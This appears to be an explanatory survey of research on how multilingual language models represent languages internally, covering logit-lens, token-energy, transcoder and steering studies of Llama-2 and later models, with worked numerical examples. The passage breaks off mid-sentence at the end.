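# Shared multilingual representations and latent languages inside language models

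## The question and the tools for reading hidden states

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. Most are trained on text in which one language, usually English, far outweighs the rest. For example, *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training text of Llama-2, a family of models Meta released in 2023, was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. Llama-2 still completes Chinese sentences. Researchers studying shared multilingual representations ask what happens inside such a network between a prompt in one language and the answer, and how far the network uses the same internal states for the same meaning in different languages.

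A competent model completes the English prompt *The opposite of "small" is "* with "big", the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* with "grand", and the equivalent Chinese prompt, which asks for the opposite of 小, with 大. The prompts share almost no words, but the task is the same. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers whether the company's model, Claude, consists of a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running side by side, or whether the languages have a common core. A third, popular view is that the model translates everything into English and back. Deciding what would count as evidence for any of these views requires knowing what can be observed inside a model.

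### From tokens to predictions

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Common English words are often single tokens, while words in other languages more often break into several. Some tokens, such as "an", belong to English, French and German, which can make it hard to tell what language a token is in.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position by itself. The vector at one position after a given layer is the hidden state; papers also call it a latent or a residual-stream state. A layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. Write $h_{i,j}$ for the hidden state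 at position $i$ after layer $j$. Then

$$h_{i,j} = h_{i,j-1} + \Delta_{i,j},$$

where $\Delta_{i,j}$ is whatever layer $j$ computes from the states that the layer below left at position $i$ and at all earlier positions. The vector keeps the same length all the way up. In the largest Llama-2 it has 8,192 numbers and passes through 80 layers.

At the top, the model has to turn the last hidden state $h$ into a prediction of the next token. It multiplies $h$ by the unembedding, a matrix $U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, $z = Uh$, holds one score per token, the logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

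$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Uh), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and the scores after the Chinese prompt were 3 for 大, 2 for "big" and 0 for "grand". The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. Each score is the dot product of $h$ with one row of $U$, so among rows of similar length, a token scores high when the hidden state points in the same direction as its row. A forward pass is the full computation from the prompt to a probability for every token. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass.

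### Three hypotheses and what each predicts

Under separate processing, the French and the Chinese prompt run through different machinery that happens to give equivalent answers. This is possible even though only 0.13 per cent of Llama-2's training data was Chinese. The model trained on two trillion tokens, so that share comes to 2.6 billion, enough to learn a good deal of Chinese from Chinese text alone. If the hypothesis is right, the middle-layer states for *petit* should resemble those of other French text more than those of "small", and few internal components should respond similarly to a sentence and its translation. If an experimenter copies a middle-layer state from the French run into the English run, the English machinery should be unable to use it. The output should then degrade or turn French, rather than become the English word for what the French state meant.

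Under the pivot hypothesis, the model translates its input into English, finds the answer there and translates it back. Users can do this explicitly by translating a prompt into English before they submit it, and Wendler and colleagues cite several studies in which this gave good results. They ask whether the same thing happens implicitly, within one forward pass. An Estonian news report that they quote assumed that it does, saying that the machine thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment. If so, the middle layers should hold English words whatever the language of the prompt, first "small" and then "big". A middle-layer state from the English run should also work when an experimenter puts it into the French run, since the French run would also be using English at that depth. The model would need some other way to carry distinctions that English words do not make,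 such as the one between *tu* and *vous*. A model trained without English would need another pivot language or would have no such stage.

The remaining hypothesis is that the languages share concepts. Early layers turn the tokens of each language into a representation of meaning, middle layers compute with that representation, and late layers produce words in the language of the answer. Researchers call the proposed middle region a concept space. The states of a sentence and its translation should be close together there, and as close for French and Chinese as for French and English. An experimenter should also be able to change the concept and the language separately, exchanging "small" for "hot" and still getting an answer in French, or exchanging French for Chinese and still getting the opposite of "small".

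The pivot hypothesis and the shared-concept hypothesis are hard to tell apart, which causes much of the disagreement in the field. Both are consistent with English words appearing in the middle layers and with successful swaps between English and French. Wendler and colleagues found such words in Llama-2 but concluded that the model works with concepts that lean towards English, because English words may lie nearest to those concepts in a space of meanings learned mostly from English text. Better evidence comes from cases where English could hardly be the medium, such as models trained on no English at all. The term "pivot language" is also used in two senses. It usually means an actual language through which content passes on its way from input to output, but *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the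 shared representation itself, even in a model without English.

### Reading words and languages from a hidden state

The hidden state has the same length after every layer, so an experimenter can multiply a middle-layer state by $U$ as though it were the last one. The blogger nostalgebraist described this method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* and called it the logit lens. On GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, the first layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and later layers gave better ones that were often close to the final answer well before the last layer. The method could have failed, because a network could rotate its hidden states at every layer without losing information, and multiplying them by $U$ would then not give meaningful guesses. GPT-2 probably doesn't do this because each layer only adds to the state below, which makes it easy to keep one set of coordinates throughout.

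The logit lens shows which tokens a hidden state already favours. It misses most of what else the state may hold, since a component of $h$ at right angles to the rows of $U$ changes no score, however much later layers depend on it. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but at that position the lens ranks the word low until the very last layers. The network must have held the word somewhere to copy it. So if the lens doesn't show a word in the middle layers, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. If it shows an English word, that means only that the word's row of $U$ matches the state better than other rows do.

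In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues could not get plausible predictions from BLOOM or GPT-Neo, two open models, with the logit lens. They suggested that this was because a network's representation of the same feature drifts from layer to layer. Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained so that the corrected state predicts the model's final output. It works on more layers and more models, but it is poorly suited to studying which language a model uses internally. If a French prompt passes through an English-leaning state, training pushes the correction to turn that state into French, which hides the English stage. Wendler and colleagues used the plain logit lens for that reason.

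A lens gives tokens, so identifying a language takes a further step. The usual method takes a prompt with a known answer and adds up, for each candidate language, the probability of all tokens that could begin the answer in that language. The language with the highest total is the latent language of the hidden state, which may differ from the languages of the prompt and the answer. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) write this probability as $q(\ell) \approx \Pr(Z = \ell \mid h)$, the probability that a variable $Z$ takes the value of language $\ell$ given the state $h$, and stress that nobody observes $Z$. The latent language is therefore an estimate that depends on the probe, and should not be treated as a setting inside the model that the probe uncovers.

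Other probes compare the positions of hidden states without using the vocabulary. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, applied this approach to mBERT, Google's model for 104 languages. They took 5,000 pairs of English and German sentences, averaged the hidden states of each sentence into one vector, and computed the average displacement from an English vector to its German counterpart. When they added this average to an English sentence's vector, the nearest German vector belonged to the correct translation more than half the time in all but the bottom layers. So the German vectors were arranged much like the English ones, but in a different place.

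In a later version of the idea, Bayazit and colleagues fit a distribution of hidden states for each language at every layer, then check which distribution a new state fits best. This kind of probe can assign a language to a state even when the state doesn't decode to a sensible word. However, the label may reflect script, topic or how words split into tokens rather than language, and it often differs from the logit lens result for the same state.

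### Features and attribution graphs

A model needs to represent many things that have no token of their own, such as the fact that a text is in French or that a question asks for an opposite. Researchers try to identify these as features, which are directions in the model's activations that each respond to one interpretable property of the text. Single neurons are rarely suitable as features, since most take part in several unrelated functions. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A feature is language-agnostic if it responds to the same meaning in several languages, and language-specific if it is active mainly on text in one language. People label a feature by reading passages on which it is active, so the label is a human judgement.

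To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network, on the language model's activations. It approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, so researchers can count how many features a sentence shares with its translation. It does not show how earlier layers produced those features or whether later layers use them, and the sum leaves out part of the hidden state.

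A cross-layer transcoder aims at the computation itself. It learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from their inputs, with sparse features in between, and each feature can write to several later layers. In the notation of Harrasse and colleagues, where $h_\ell$ is now the input to the MLP at layer $\ell$, the features and the reconstructed output at layer $\ell'$ are

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{enc}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{dec}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{dec}^{\ell'}.$$

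ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the training penalises both errors in $\hat m$ and large numbers of active features. The result is a stand-in for the model whose parts people can name. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The stand-in is imperfect because it reuses the attention patterns of the original run instead of modelling attention, and its errors go into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret.

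Researchers can use the transcoder to draw an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. The method freezes the attention patterns and the other nonlinear steps, so that one feature's influence on another is the product of what the first feature writes, the effect of the route between them, and how strongly the second feature reads it. A full graph is far too large to look at, so Harrasse and colleagues keep only the features that together account for 80 per cent of the effect on the final score, and the links that account for 95 per cent of the effect along links.

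An attribution graph shows step by step how a prompt led to an answer, which no lens can do. But it describes the stand-in model, and it misses influence that works by changing which tokens the model attends to. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. They treat their graphs as hypotheses to test on the real model.

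### Changing hidden states

To run such a test, an experimenter changes something inside the model and observes the output. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other at a chosen layer and position, and lets the later layers compute as usual. Lindsey and colleagues apply the same logic to groups of features. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. If it uses an internal representation of Texas to reach that answer, replacing that representation with another state's should change the capital it gives. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. Testing the three hypotheses requires the same kind of evidence, with languages in place of states.

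When a patch has the intended effect, it shows that later layers can use information in the copied state. It does not show which information caused the effect, because a hidden state encodes the topic, the language, the task and much else at once. Swapping a feature instead only partly solves this problem. A patch with no effect is even harder to interpret, because the same information may reach the output from another position. Patching also mixes two runs, and the result may be unlike anything that occurs in the model's normal use.

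Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states and needs no second run at the time. Lindsey and colleagues used it on rhyming couplets, where they had found that features for a line's final word were active before the line began. They injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. Steering shows that a direction can bring about a behaviour, but not that it ordinarily does, because the experimenter sets the strength and a strong enough injection may produce effects that never occur otherwise. In the Dallas experiment, places that were not US states needed a larger injection to change the answer, perhaps because they fit the circuit less well.

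### Latent language and written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that receives a question in French may write its chain of thought in English. Anyone can see which language it uses, because the chain of thought is ordinary output. The latent language is a property of the hidden states within each forward pass, including the passes that produce the chain of thought, and researchers can only estimate it with a probe.

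A model's written account of its reasoning need not match its hidden computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. A chain of thought in English is therefore not proof that the hidden states pivot through English, and the same holds for French.

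### Earlier work on encoder models

Much of this research began with encoders, models that read a whole sentence and fill in missing words but do not generate text. Researchers mostly studied mBERT and XLM-R, a later model with more training data, neither of which was trained on translations. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested mBERT on five tasks and 39 languages and found that what it learned from labelled examples in one language carried over to others about as well as with the best published methods. Pires and colleagues trained it to label parts of speech in Urdu and got 91 per cent accuracy in Hindi, which uses a different script, but only 49 per cent when they went from English to Japanese. Conneau and colleagues, in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), traced the effect to shared parameters, since transfer fell to chance when each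 language had its own token embeddings and its own bottom six layers. Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, reset the two lowest layers of mBERT to random values before training it to parse English. This lowered its score by 0.96 points in English and by an average of 15.77 in other languages, while resetting the top two layers made almost no difference in either. They also found that the states of parallel sentences grew more alike up to layer 5 and less alike after it, though they noted that an earlier study of a different task had seen no such alignment. The sharing was only partial, since Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, could still identify the language of a sentence from its averaged hidden states with about 95 per cent accuracy in both models, and with about 85 per cent after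 subtracting the average vector of each language. These results are evidence against fully separate processing, at least in encoders, but none of the experiments tested whether the shared states favoured English words.

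## Llama-2: English words in the middle layers

In February 2024, Wendler and colleagues published an experiment on which language's words Llama-2's middle layers favour. They believed nobody had tested this, although many researchers and journalists assumed the answer was English. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

Llama-2 suited the question because Meta had released its parameters and disclosed the language mix of its training text. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) points out that few developers disclose this mix. The paper estimated it for other popular open models from the languages of text they generate at random, and these estimates also show a strong bias towards English. The experiment covered all three sizes of Llama-2, which have 7 billion parameters (32 layers), 13 billion (40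 layers) and 70 billion (80 layers).

### Prompts with one right answer

The researchers needed prompts whose next word was obvious and could belong to only one language, so that they could tell which language the logit lens was showing. They began with Chinese, which has many one-token words in Llama-2's vocabulary and does not put spaces between words. They chose 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that were a single token and had a single-token English translation. Then they translated these words into German, French and Russian and removed any translation that began with the same token as the English word. French "photographier", for example, begins with "photo", so if the lens showed "photo", the word could be French or English. This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

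The words went into three kinds of prompt. A French-to-Chinese translation prompt gives four French words with their translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. A repetition prompt has the same layout, but each Chinese word is paired with itself, so the model only has to copy. A cloze prompt gives two solved examples, then a sentence that describes something but leaves out its name. For Chinese output, there were 353 translation prompts (from German, French and Russian combined) and 139 prompts for each of the other two tasks.

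For every prompt, the researchers applied the logit lens after each layer and recorded the probability of the correct word in the output language and of its English equivalent. For "flower", they counted the whole word and the prefixes "f", "fl" and "flow", each with and without a leading space. For Chinese, they also counted the byte tokens that Llama-2 can use to spell out a character. The two probabilities usually add up to less than 1 because the lens also assigns some probability to unrelated tokens.

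### From "fleur" to 花

One translation prompt ends with the line *Français: "fleur" - 中文: "*, where 中文 means "Chinese" and the correct continuation is 花. The lens reads the hidden state at the last token, the opening quotation mark. Before the first layer, this state represents only a quotation mark, so any information about flowers, or about the answer having to be Chinese, must arrive from earlier positions through attention. The measurements therefore cover only the position where the model produces its answer, and would not detect an English translation made earlier, at the position of "fleur".

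In Llama-2-7B, the last layer correctly ranks 花 highest, but the middle layers rank "flower" highest, although the prompt contains no English. Averaged over all the translation prompts into Chinese, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent has noticeable probability in the first half of the 32 layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises sharply and then declines, while the Chinese word's grows slowly. The Chinese word then overtakes the English one and jumps in the last five layers. The word in the input language ("fleur" in this example) stays at zero throughout.

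The pattern was the same in the two larger models and with the cloze prompts. When the output language was German, French or Russian, English words again appeared in the middle layers, and words in the output language replaced them near the end.

### Three phases in the 70B model

Wendler and colleagues looked most closely at the 70B model translating into Chinese. Besides the two word probabilities, they tracked the entropy of the lens's prediction, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary. An entropy of $H$ bits is what a uniform choice among $2^H$ tokens would have. With 32,000 tokens the maximum is about 15 bits. They also tracked token energy, a measure of how closely a hidden state lines up with the vocabulary as a whole. The 80 layers fell into three phases:

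| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits is equivalent to a uniform choice among about 16,000 tokens, so the lens gives almost no prediction in the first 40 layers. From layer 41, the entropy is equivalent to a choice among two to four tokens. It drops at about the depth where English appears and stays low through the change to Chinese.

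The researchers match these phases to the stages of the shared-concept hypothesis. They propose that in the first 40 layers, the model joins tokens that belong to one word and words that belong together. Layers 41 to 70 are the concept space, where the state carries the idea of a flower along with the context and the language the answer should be in. In the last ten layers, the model drops whatever it no longer needs to produce the word.

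The account of the first 40 layers has the weakest support. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose a script, warns that logit-lens readings can be badly calibrated, especially in early layers, because models are never trained to apply the unembedding to middle-layer states. The study used only the last ten layers. High entropy in the first half of Llama-2 may mean that the model has not yet computed an answer, or that the answer is encoded in a form the lens can't decode.

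### What token energy measures

Token energy compares the hidden state with every row of the unembedding $U$. Let $v$ be the number of tokens and $\hat U$ the matrix $U$ with each row rescaled to length 1. The square of the energy is

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat U h\rVert^2 / \lVert h\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat U \hat U^{\top}\rVert_F^2}.$$

Dividing $\hat U h$ by the length of $h$ gives the cosine between the state and each of the $v$ tokens. A cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The numerator is the average of the squares of these cosines. In the denominator, $\hat U \hat U^{\top}$ is a table of the cosines between all pairs of tokens. Its squared Frobenius norm, marked $F$, is the sum of the squares of all $v^2$ entries, and dividing by $v^2$ gives their average. The energy is therefore 1 if a state lines up with the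 vocabulary as well as a randomly chosen token does, and 0 if it is at right angles to every token.

At an energy of 20 per cent, $E^2 = 0.04$, so the average squared cosine between the state and the tokens is 0.04 times the figure for a typical token. Near the output, where the energy is 30 per cent, it is still only 0.09 times that figure.

The rows of $U$ in the 70B model span all 8,192 dimensions, so no part of the state is at right angles to the whole vocabulary. But the rows vary more along some directions than others. The quarter of directions with the most variance account for half of the total, and the top 54 per cent account for four fifths. A state can therefore have most of its length in directions that hardly affect the scores. Low energy in layers 41 to 70 means that the lens's "flower" reflects a small part of what the state contains. The rest may be the context, the required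 output language or intermediate results for later layers.

The lens can still give one token a high probability at such low energy because the vectors are long. Normalisation fixes the length of each state at $\sqrt{8192}$, about 90.5, and the rows of $U$ have an average length of 1.52. If one token's cosine with the state is 0.05 higher than another's, its score is higher by about $90.5 \times 1.52 \times 0.05 \approx 6.9$, which makes it roughly a thousand times as probable as the other.

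### How a concept can decode to an English word

Wendler and colleagues use a three-dimensional sketch to illustrate how a concept can lean towards English. The following numbers are invented, but follow the same idea. Suppose hidden states have only three coordinates, for the concept, the language and everything else, and the vocabulary has four tokens:

| Token | Concept | Language | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
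| flower | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 花 (flower) | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| mountain | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 山 (mountain) | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |

In the concept column, positive numbers stand for flowers and negative numbers for mountains. In the language column, positive numbers stand for English and negative numbers for Chinese. Each row is a vector of length 1. The English rows have somewhat larger concept coordinates than the Chinese rows, a bias that Wendler and colleagues attribute to training mostly on English.

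The middle-layer state $h = (9, 0, 40)$ represents a flower, and its language coordinate is zero, so it is no more English than Chinese. Its score for "flower" is $0.8 \times 9 = 7.2$ and its score for 花 is $0.6 \times 9 = 5.4$. The scores for the two mountain tokens are −7.2 and −5.4. After the softmax, "flower" has a probability of 86 per cent and 花 has 14 per cent, so a researcher using a logit lens would report that the state is in English.

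Yet the state is about 80 degrees away from the vector for "flower". Most of its length is in the third coordinate, where every token's vector is zero. The four tokens are spread evenly over the plane of the first two coordinates, so token energy here is the share of the state's length that lies in that plane. The state's length is 41, so the energy is 9/41, or 22 per cent.

Suppose later layers move the language coordinate to −8 and reduce the third to 39.2, which keeps the length at 41. The score for "flower" falls to 2.4, the score for 花 rises to 11.8, and 花 now has more than 99.9 per cent of the probability. The energy rises to 29 per cent. The lens output has changed from "flower" to 花, although the model never represented an English word or translated one.

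This is a possible explanation of the Llama-2 results, but a true English stage could produce much the same readings. For example, the state $(7.2, 5.4, 40)$ also has length 41, but in the plane of the tokens it points exactly along "flower", so it represents an English word with a lot of other information attached. The lens gives "flower" more than 99.9 per cent, and the token energy is again 22 per cent. A state with low token energy has room for other information but may still contain the English word.

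The invented state for the neutral concept gives 花 a probability of 14 per cent, while the one for the English word gives it a probability close to zero. In Llama-2, the Chinese probability rises slowly while English still leads, as it would if the states held concepts. This is weak evidence because the curves are averages, which would also rise slowly if individual prompts switched abruptly to Chinese at different layers.

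Another of the paper's results suggests that the states favour English itself. The researchers plotted the 70B model's states and the tokens in two dimensions as it translated German into Chinese. The English and Chinese tokens formed separate clusters, and the states passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. The researchers infer that a state raises the probability of a whole language as well as that of the right word. The neutral state in the example would not favour English in this way, since it gives "mountain" almost no probability. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) finds a similar effect in a newer model by measuring the total probability of English function words, the grammatical words that do not name the thing to be translated. On prompts for translation from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, this total rose from about 1 per cent at layer 16 to 47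 per cent at layer 22, then fell to 3 per cent by layer 33. Some of the rise may come from the prompt, since English was the input language. Still, middle layers seem able to favour English in general, before and independently of any particular concept.

The lens does not always show English, though. Nina Rimsky (2023), in *decoding intermediate activations in llama 2 7b*, wrote a tool for applying it to Llama-2, and Wendler and colleagues used her code. She tried it on the English prompt "The capital of Germany is". The first tokens related to cities appeared at layer 11. They were "Metropol" and "grad", which come from other languages. Relevant English words appeared at layer 14, and "Berlin" began to emerge at layer 19. This is a single example, but "grad" would be hard to explain if the middle layers stayed in English, and is easier to explain if the state held something like the concept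 of a city.

Wendler and colleagues therefore call English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". Their data do not prove this interpretation, and settling the question requires experiments that change the hidden states. Members of the same group ran such experiments later in 2024 and reported evidence for concept representations that are not tied to any language (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*).

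### Is the unembedding to blame?

The English might come from the lens itself. *Week 1*, a page from a Northeastern University course on interpretability, has students reproduce the result and design experiments to test two rival explanations. One is that the unembedding, which was trained mostly on English, projects almost any vector onto English tokens. The other is that the pattern is an artefact of tokenization. The page also notes that the lens can't show whether the model uses these English-looking states or merely produces them along the way.

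The simple version of the biased-unembedding explanation fails. If $U$ turned any vector into English, English would also lead in the first 40 layers, where the lens output is nearly uniform noise. A general bias toward English tokens also would not pick out "flower" from thousands of English words, so the state must contain information about flowers.

A subtler version of the objection is that the English rows of $U$ may simply lie closer to the directions the model uses for concepts, as they do in the invented example. This is close to what Wendler and colleagues propose, and the remaining disagreement is over where the bias is. If it is only in $U$, the model's internal computation might be neutral between languages and just happen to decode to English. If the concepts formed around English usage, the model might reason differently about matters that Chinese speakers categorize in another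 way. Wendler and colleagues worry about the second possibility and suggest borrowing tests from psycholinguistics, such as whether a concept carries the emotional tone it has in English. They did not run such tests, and token probabilities cannot show which possibility is correct.

### Repetition and tokenization

In the repetition task, the probability of the English word rose first for German, French and Russian, even though the model only had to copy a word it had just read, which should need no English. The probability of the output-language word did rise earlier than in the other tasks. The researchers suggest that English may come first because recognising the task as copying requires understanding the prompt, which happens only in the model's English-leaning concept space. For Chinese, however, the probability of the Chinese word rose at the same time as that of the English word,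 or faster.

The researchers suspected tokenization. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, while most of the Russian ones broke into pieces. Where a language has its own token for a word, the detour through English might be shorter. An appendix adds Estonian, which they tested on the 7B model only:

| Language | Words that are one token | Repetition task |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 of 139 (100%) | Chinese rises with English or faster |
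| French | 31 of 56 (55%) | English rises first |
| German | 45 of 104 (43%) | English rises first |
| Russian | 15 of 115 (13%) | English rises first |
| Estonian | 1 of 99 (1%) | Estonian overtakes English in the middle layers |

Estonian does not fit the tokenization explanation. It has by far the fewest single-token words, so its detour should be the longest, yet it behaved more like Chinese than any other language did. The amount of training text doesn't explain the pattern either, since Chinese and Russian each made up 0.13 per cent of it. Tokenization may still matter, but this comparison gives little support for that.

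A better comparison would change only the vocabulary. Llama-2 reused the tokenizer of the first Llama, a model trained mainly on English. Meta gave Llama 3 a larger vocabulary, and *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates that 48.5 per cent of the text used to create the added entries was not English. If tokenization caused the detour through English, Llama 3 should show less of it, although the two models also differ in many other ways.

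Estonian gave odd results on the other tasks too. In translation, the English word appeared in the middle layers as usual, but the model then produced the right Estonian word much less often than it did for the other languages. It never succeeded on the cloze prompts. The lens gave the right Estonian word a little probability in the middle layers, where English led, but none at the end. The answer was apparently at least partly present in the middle layers and then lost in the later ones. The researchers note that they counted no synonyms and that GPT-4 had written the cloze sentences, so some of the failures may come from the test.

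### Why not a trained lens?

The researchers avoided the tuned lens because its training would hide an English stage. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found another problem with trained lenses, which is that the language of the sample text can determine whether a lens reads English or Chinese from the middle layers. They used Jacobian lenses, which estimate from sample text how changes in a middle-layer state carry through to the final one. They fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens read "London" from a state in Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese-fitted lens read 伦敦 ("London") from the same state. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses disagreed about the top token on 64 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer, while two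 lenses fitted on different samples of one language disagreed on at most 10 per cent.

This criticism does not apply directly to the plain logit lens, which requires no choice of sample text, though the lens does depend on $U$, which the model learned from its own training text. He and colleagues also found support for shared concepts. When they broke each row of $U$ into a small number of components, the same component contributed most to the scores of both "London" and 伦敦. When the English-fitted and Chinese-fitted lenses chose different tokens, those tokens shared a main component 44 per cent of the time in Qwen and about 60 per cent in Ministral. The vocabulary of these models thus has something like the concept column of the invented example, at least for some words.

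### Limits of the experiment

Wendler and colleagues present their results as a first step. They studied one family of models, though a check on Mistral-7B, from another developer, showed the same pattern. The method requires access to a model's parameters, so they could not apply it to closed models such as GPT-4. They say they know little about the structure of the concept space in its full 8,192 dimensions. Anything in a hidden state that doesn't bear on the next token appears in the lens analysis only as noise.

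They also did not settle how the result depends on English dominating the training data, and suggested testing versions of Llama-2 trained on more text in other languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) later made a comparison of this kind and found that English tokens become dominant at an earlier layer in Qwen-3 than in two models adapted to Japanese.

The most serious limitation is the choice of tasks. Each prompt has one obvious answer, a common word that is often a single token. Translation prompts also require the model to carry meaning from one language to another, and going through English might be more useful there than in ordinary French or Chinese prose. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) extends the lens to longer words by adding the correct tokens of a word to the prompt one at a time and recording the probability of each next token. But the experimenter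 still has to know the answer in advance, and ordinary writing can usually continue in more than one way.

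## Free text and other probes: does the English reading hold?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied ordinary writing by having four open models continue prompts in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, such as *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'* ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"). For every word a model wrote, they then applied the logit lens to the model's layers and checked whether the word's English equivalent appeared.

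### Which words pass through English

Llama-3.1-70B continued the French prompt with *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, and in the layers before the output the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun". It showed no English counterpart for *du* or *le*. In both Llama and Aya-23-35B, a Cohere model trained on 23 languages, nouns and verbs often had English equivalents in the middle layers, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did. In one Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before Llama wrote *kweken* ("to grow"), so the model may plan some words ahead in a form that decodes to English.

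*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* gives these shares of words with an English equivalent in the hidden states:

| Model | Main training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

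Some of the matches may not be English, since words such as "water" have the same spelling in Dutch. But Mandarin has no such words, and its shares are about as high in three of the four models.

The share of words routed through English falls as the number of languages rises. The researchers also suggest that smaller models route more words through English, but Aya has the lowest average share with half as many parameters as Llama. They point out that the number of languages doesn't fully explain the differences either, since Mixtral and Llama were both trained on plenty of French and German.

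The scoring limits what the percentages show. GPT-4o compared each word with a list of English words and fragments from the lens and graded the best match from 1 to 5. A grade of 4, for a close synonym, was enough to count as a match. One example in its instructions gives a 4 to "how" as a match for Dutch *waarop* ("on which"), which is generous. The researchers checked 100 of the grades by hand. But the list contained only English, so the method cannot compare English with other candidate languages. If a middle layer had favoured a German word during a French sentence, the score would not have registered it.

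Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose meaningful words in a space close to English and process grammatical words in the language of the prompt. Their measurement does not establish the claim about grammatical words. French *du*, for example, has no fixed English equivalent, so the lack of an English match does not show that the model processed the word in French.

The lens did sometimes show words from other languages. In Llama, explicit words appeared among the decoded tokens with a frequency of 18.35 per cent for Dutch, compared with 8.13 for German and 6.25 for English. Some were Dutch words decoded from a harmless sentence about shopping. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that Meta safety-tuned the model in eight languages that did not include Dutch. But Mandarin was not among the eight either, and its figure was only 7.19 per cent, lower than that for French.

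### Steering with English vectors

Schut and colleagues also changed the hidden states. They made a topic vector by subtracting the states of one set of sentences from those of another,

$$v = h(\text{love}) - h(\text{hate}),$$

and added it to the model's states at a strength of 5. A language vector, made in the same way and added at a strength of 10, pushed the output towards the required language. A trial succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and did not collapse into stuttering. The test set had 72 target words, each with ten prompts and ten sentences per language. The researchers compared topic vectors made from sentences in different languages.

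The English vectors generally worked best, even when both the prompt and the required output were in another language. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer, although on average only 20 to 40 per cent of the layers allowed successful steering. The researchers argue that vectors from all languages should have worked equally well if the concept space were not tied to any language.

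That doesn't quite follow. Vectors for the same topic from different languages had a cosine of about 0.8, so they had much in common. English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of the common part, because the model knows English best and splits its words into fewer tokens. In Llama, the English target words averaged 1.39 tokens and the German ones 2.12. If the model turned every sentence into English in the middle layers, a vector made there from French sentences should steer just as well as one made from English sentences. The result therefore fits poorly with both a complete pivot through English and a fully language-neutral space.

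A further experiment mixed the states of two prompts that ask for the same fact. If a state is the sum of a fact and a language, a mixture of the Dutch and English prompts for Canada's capital is

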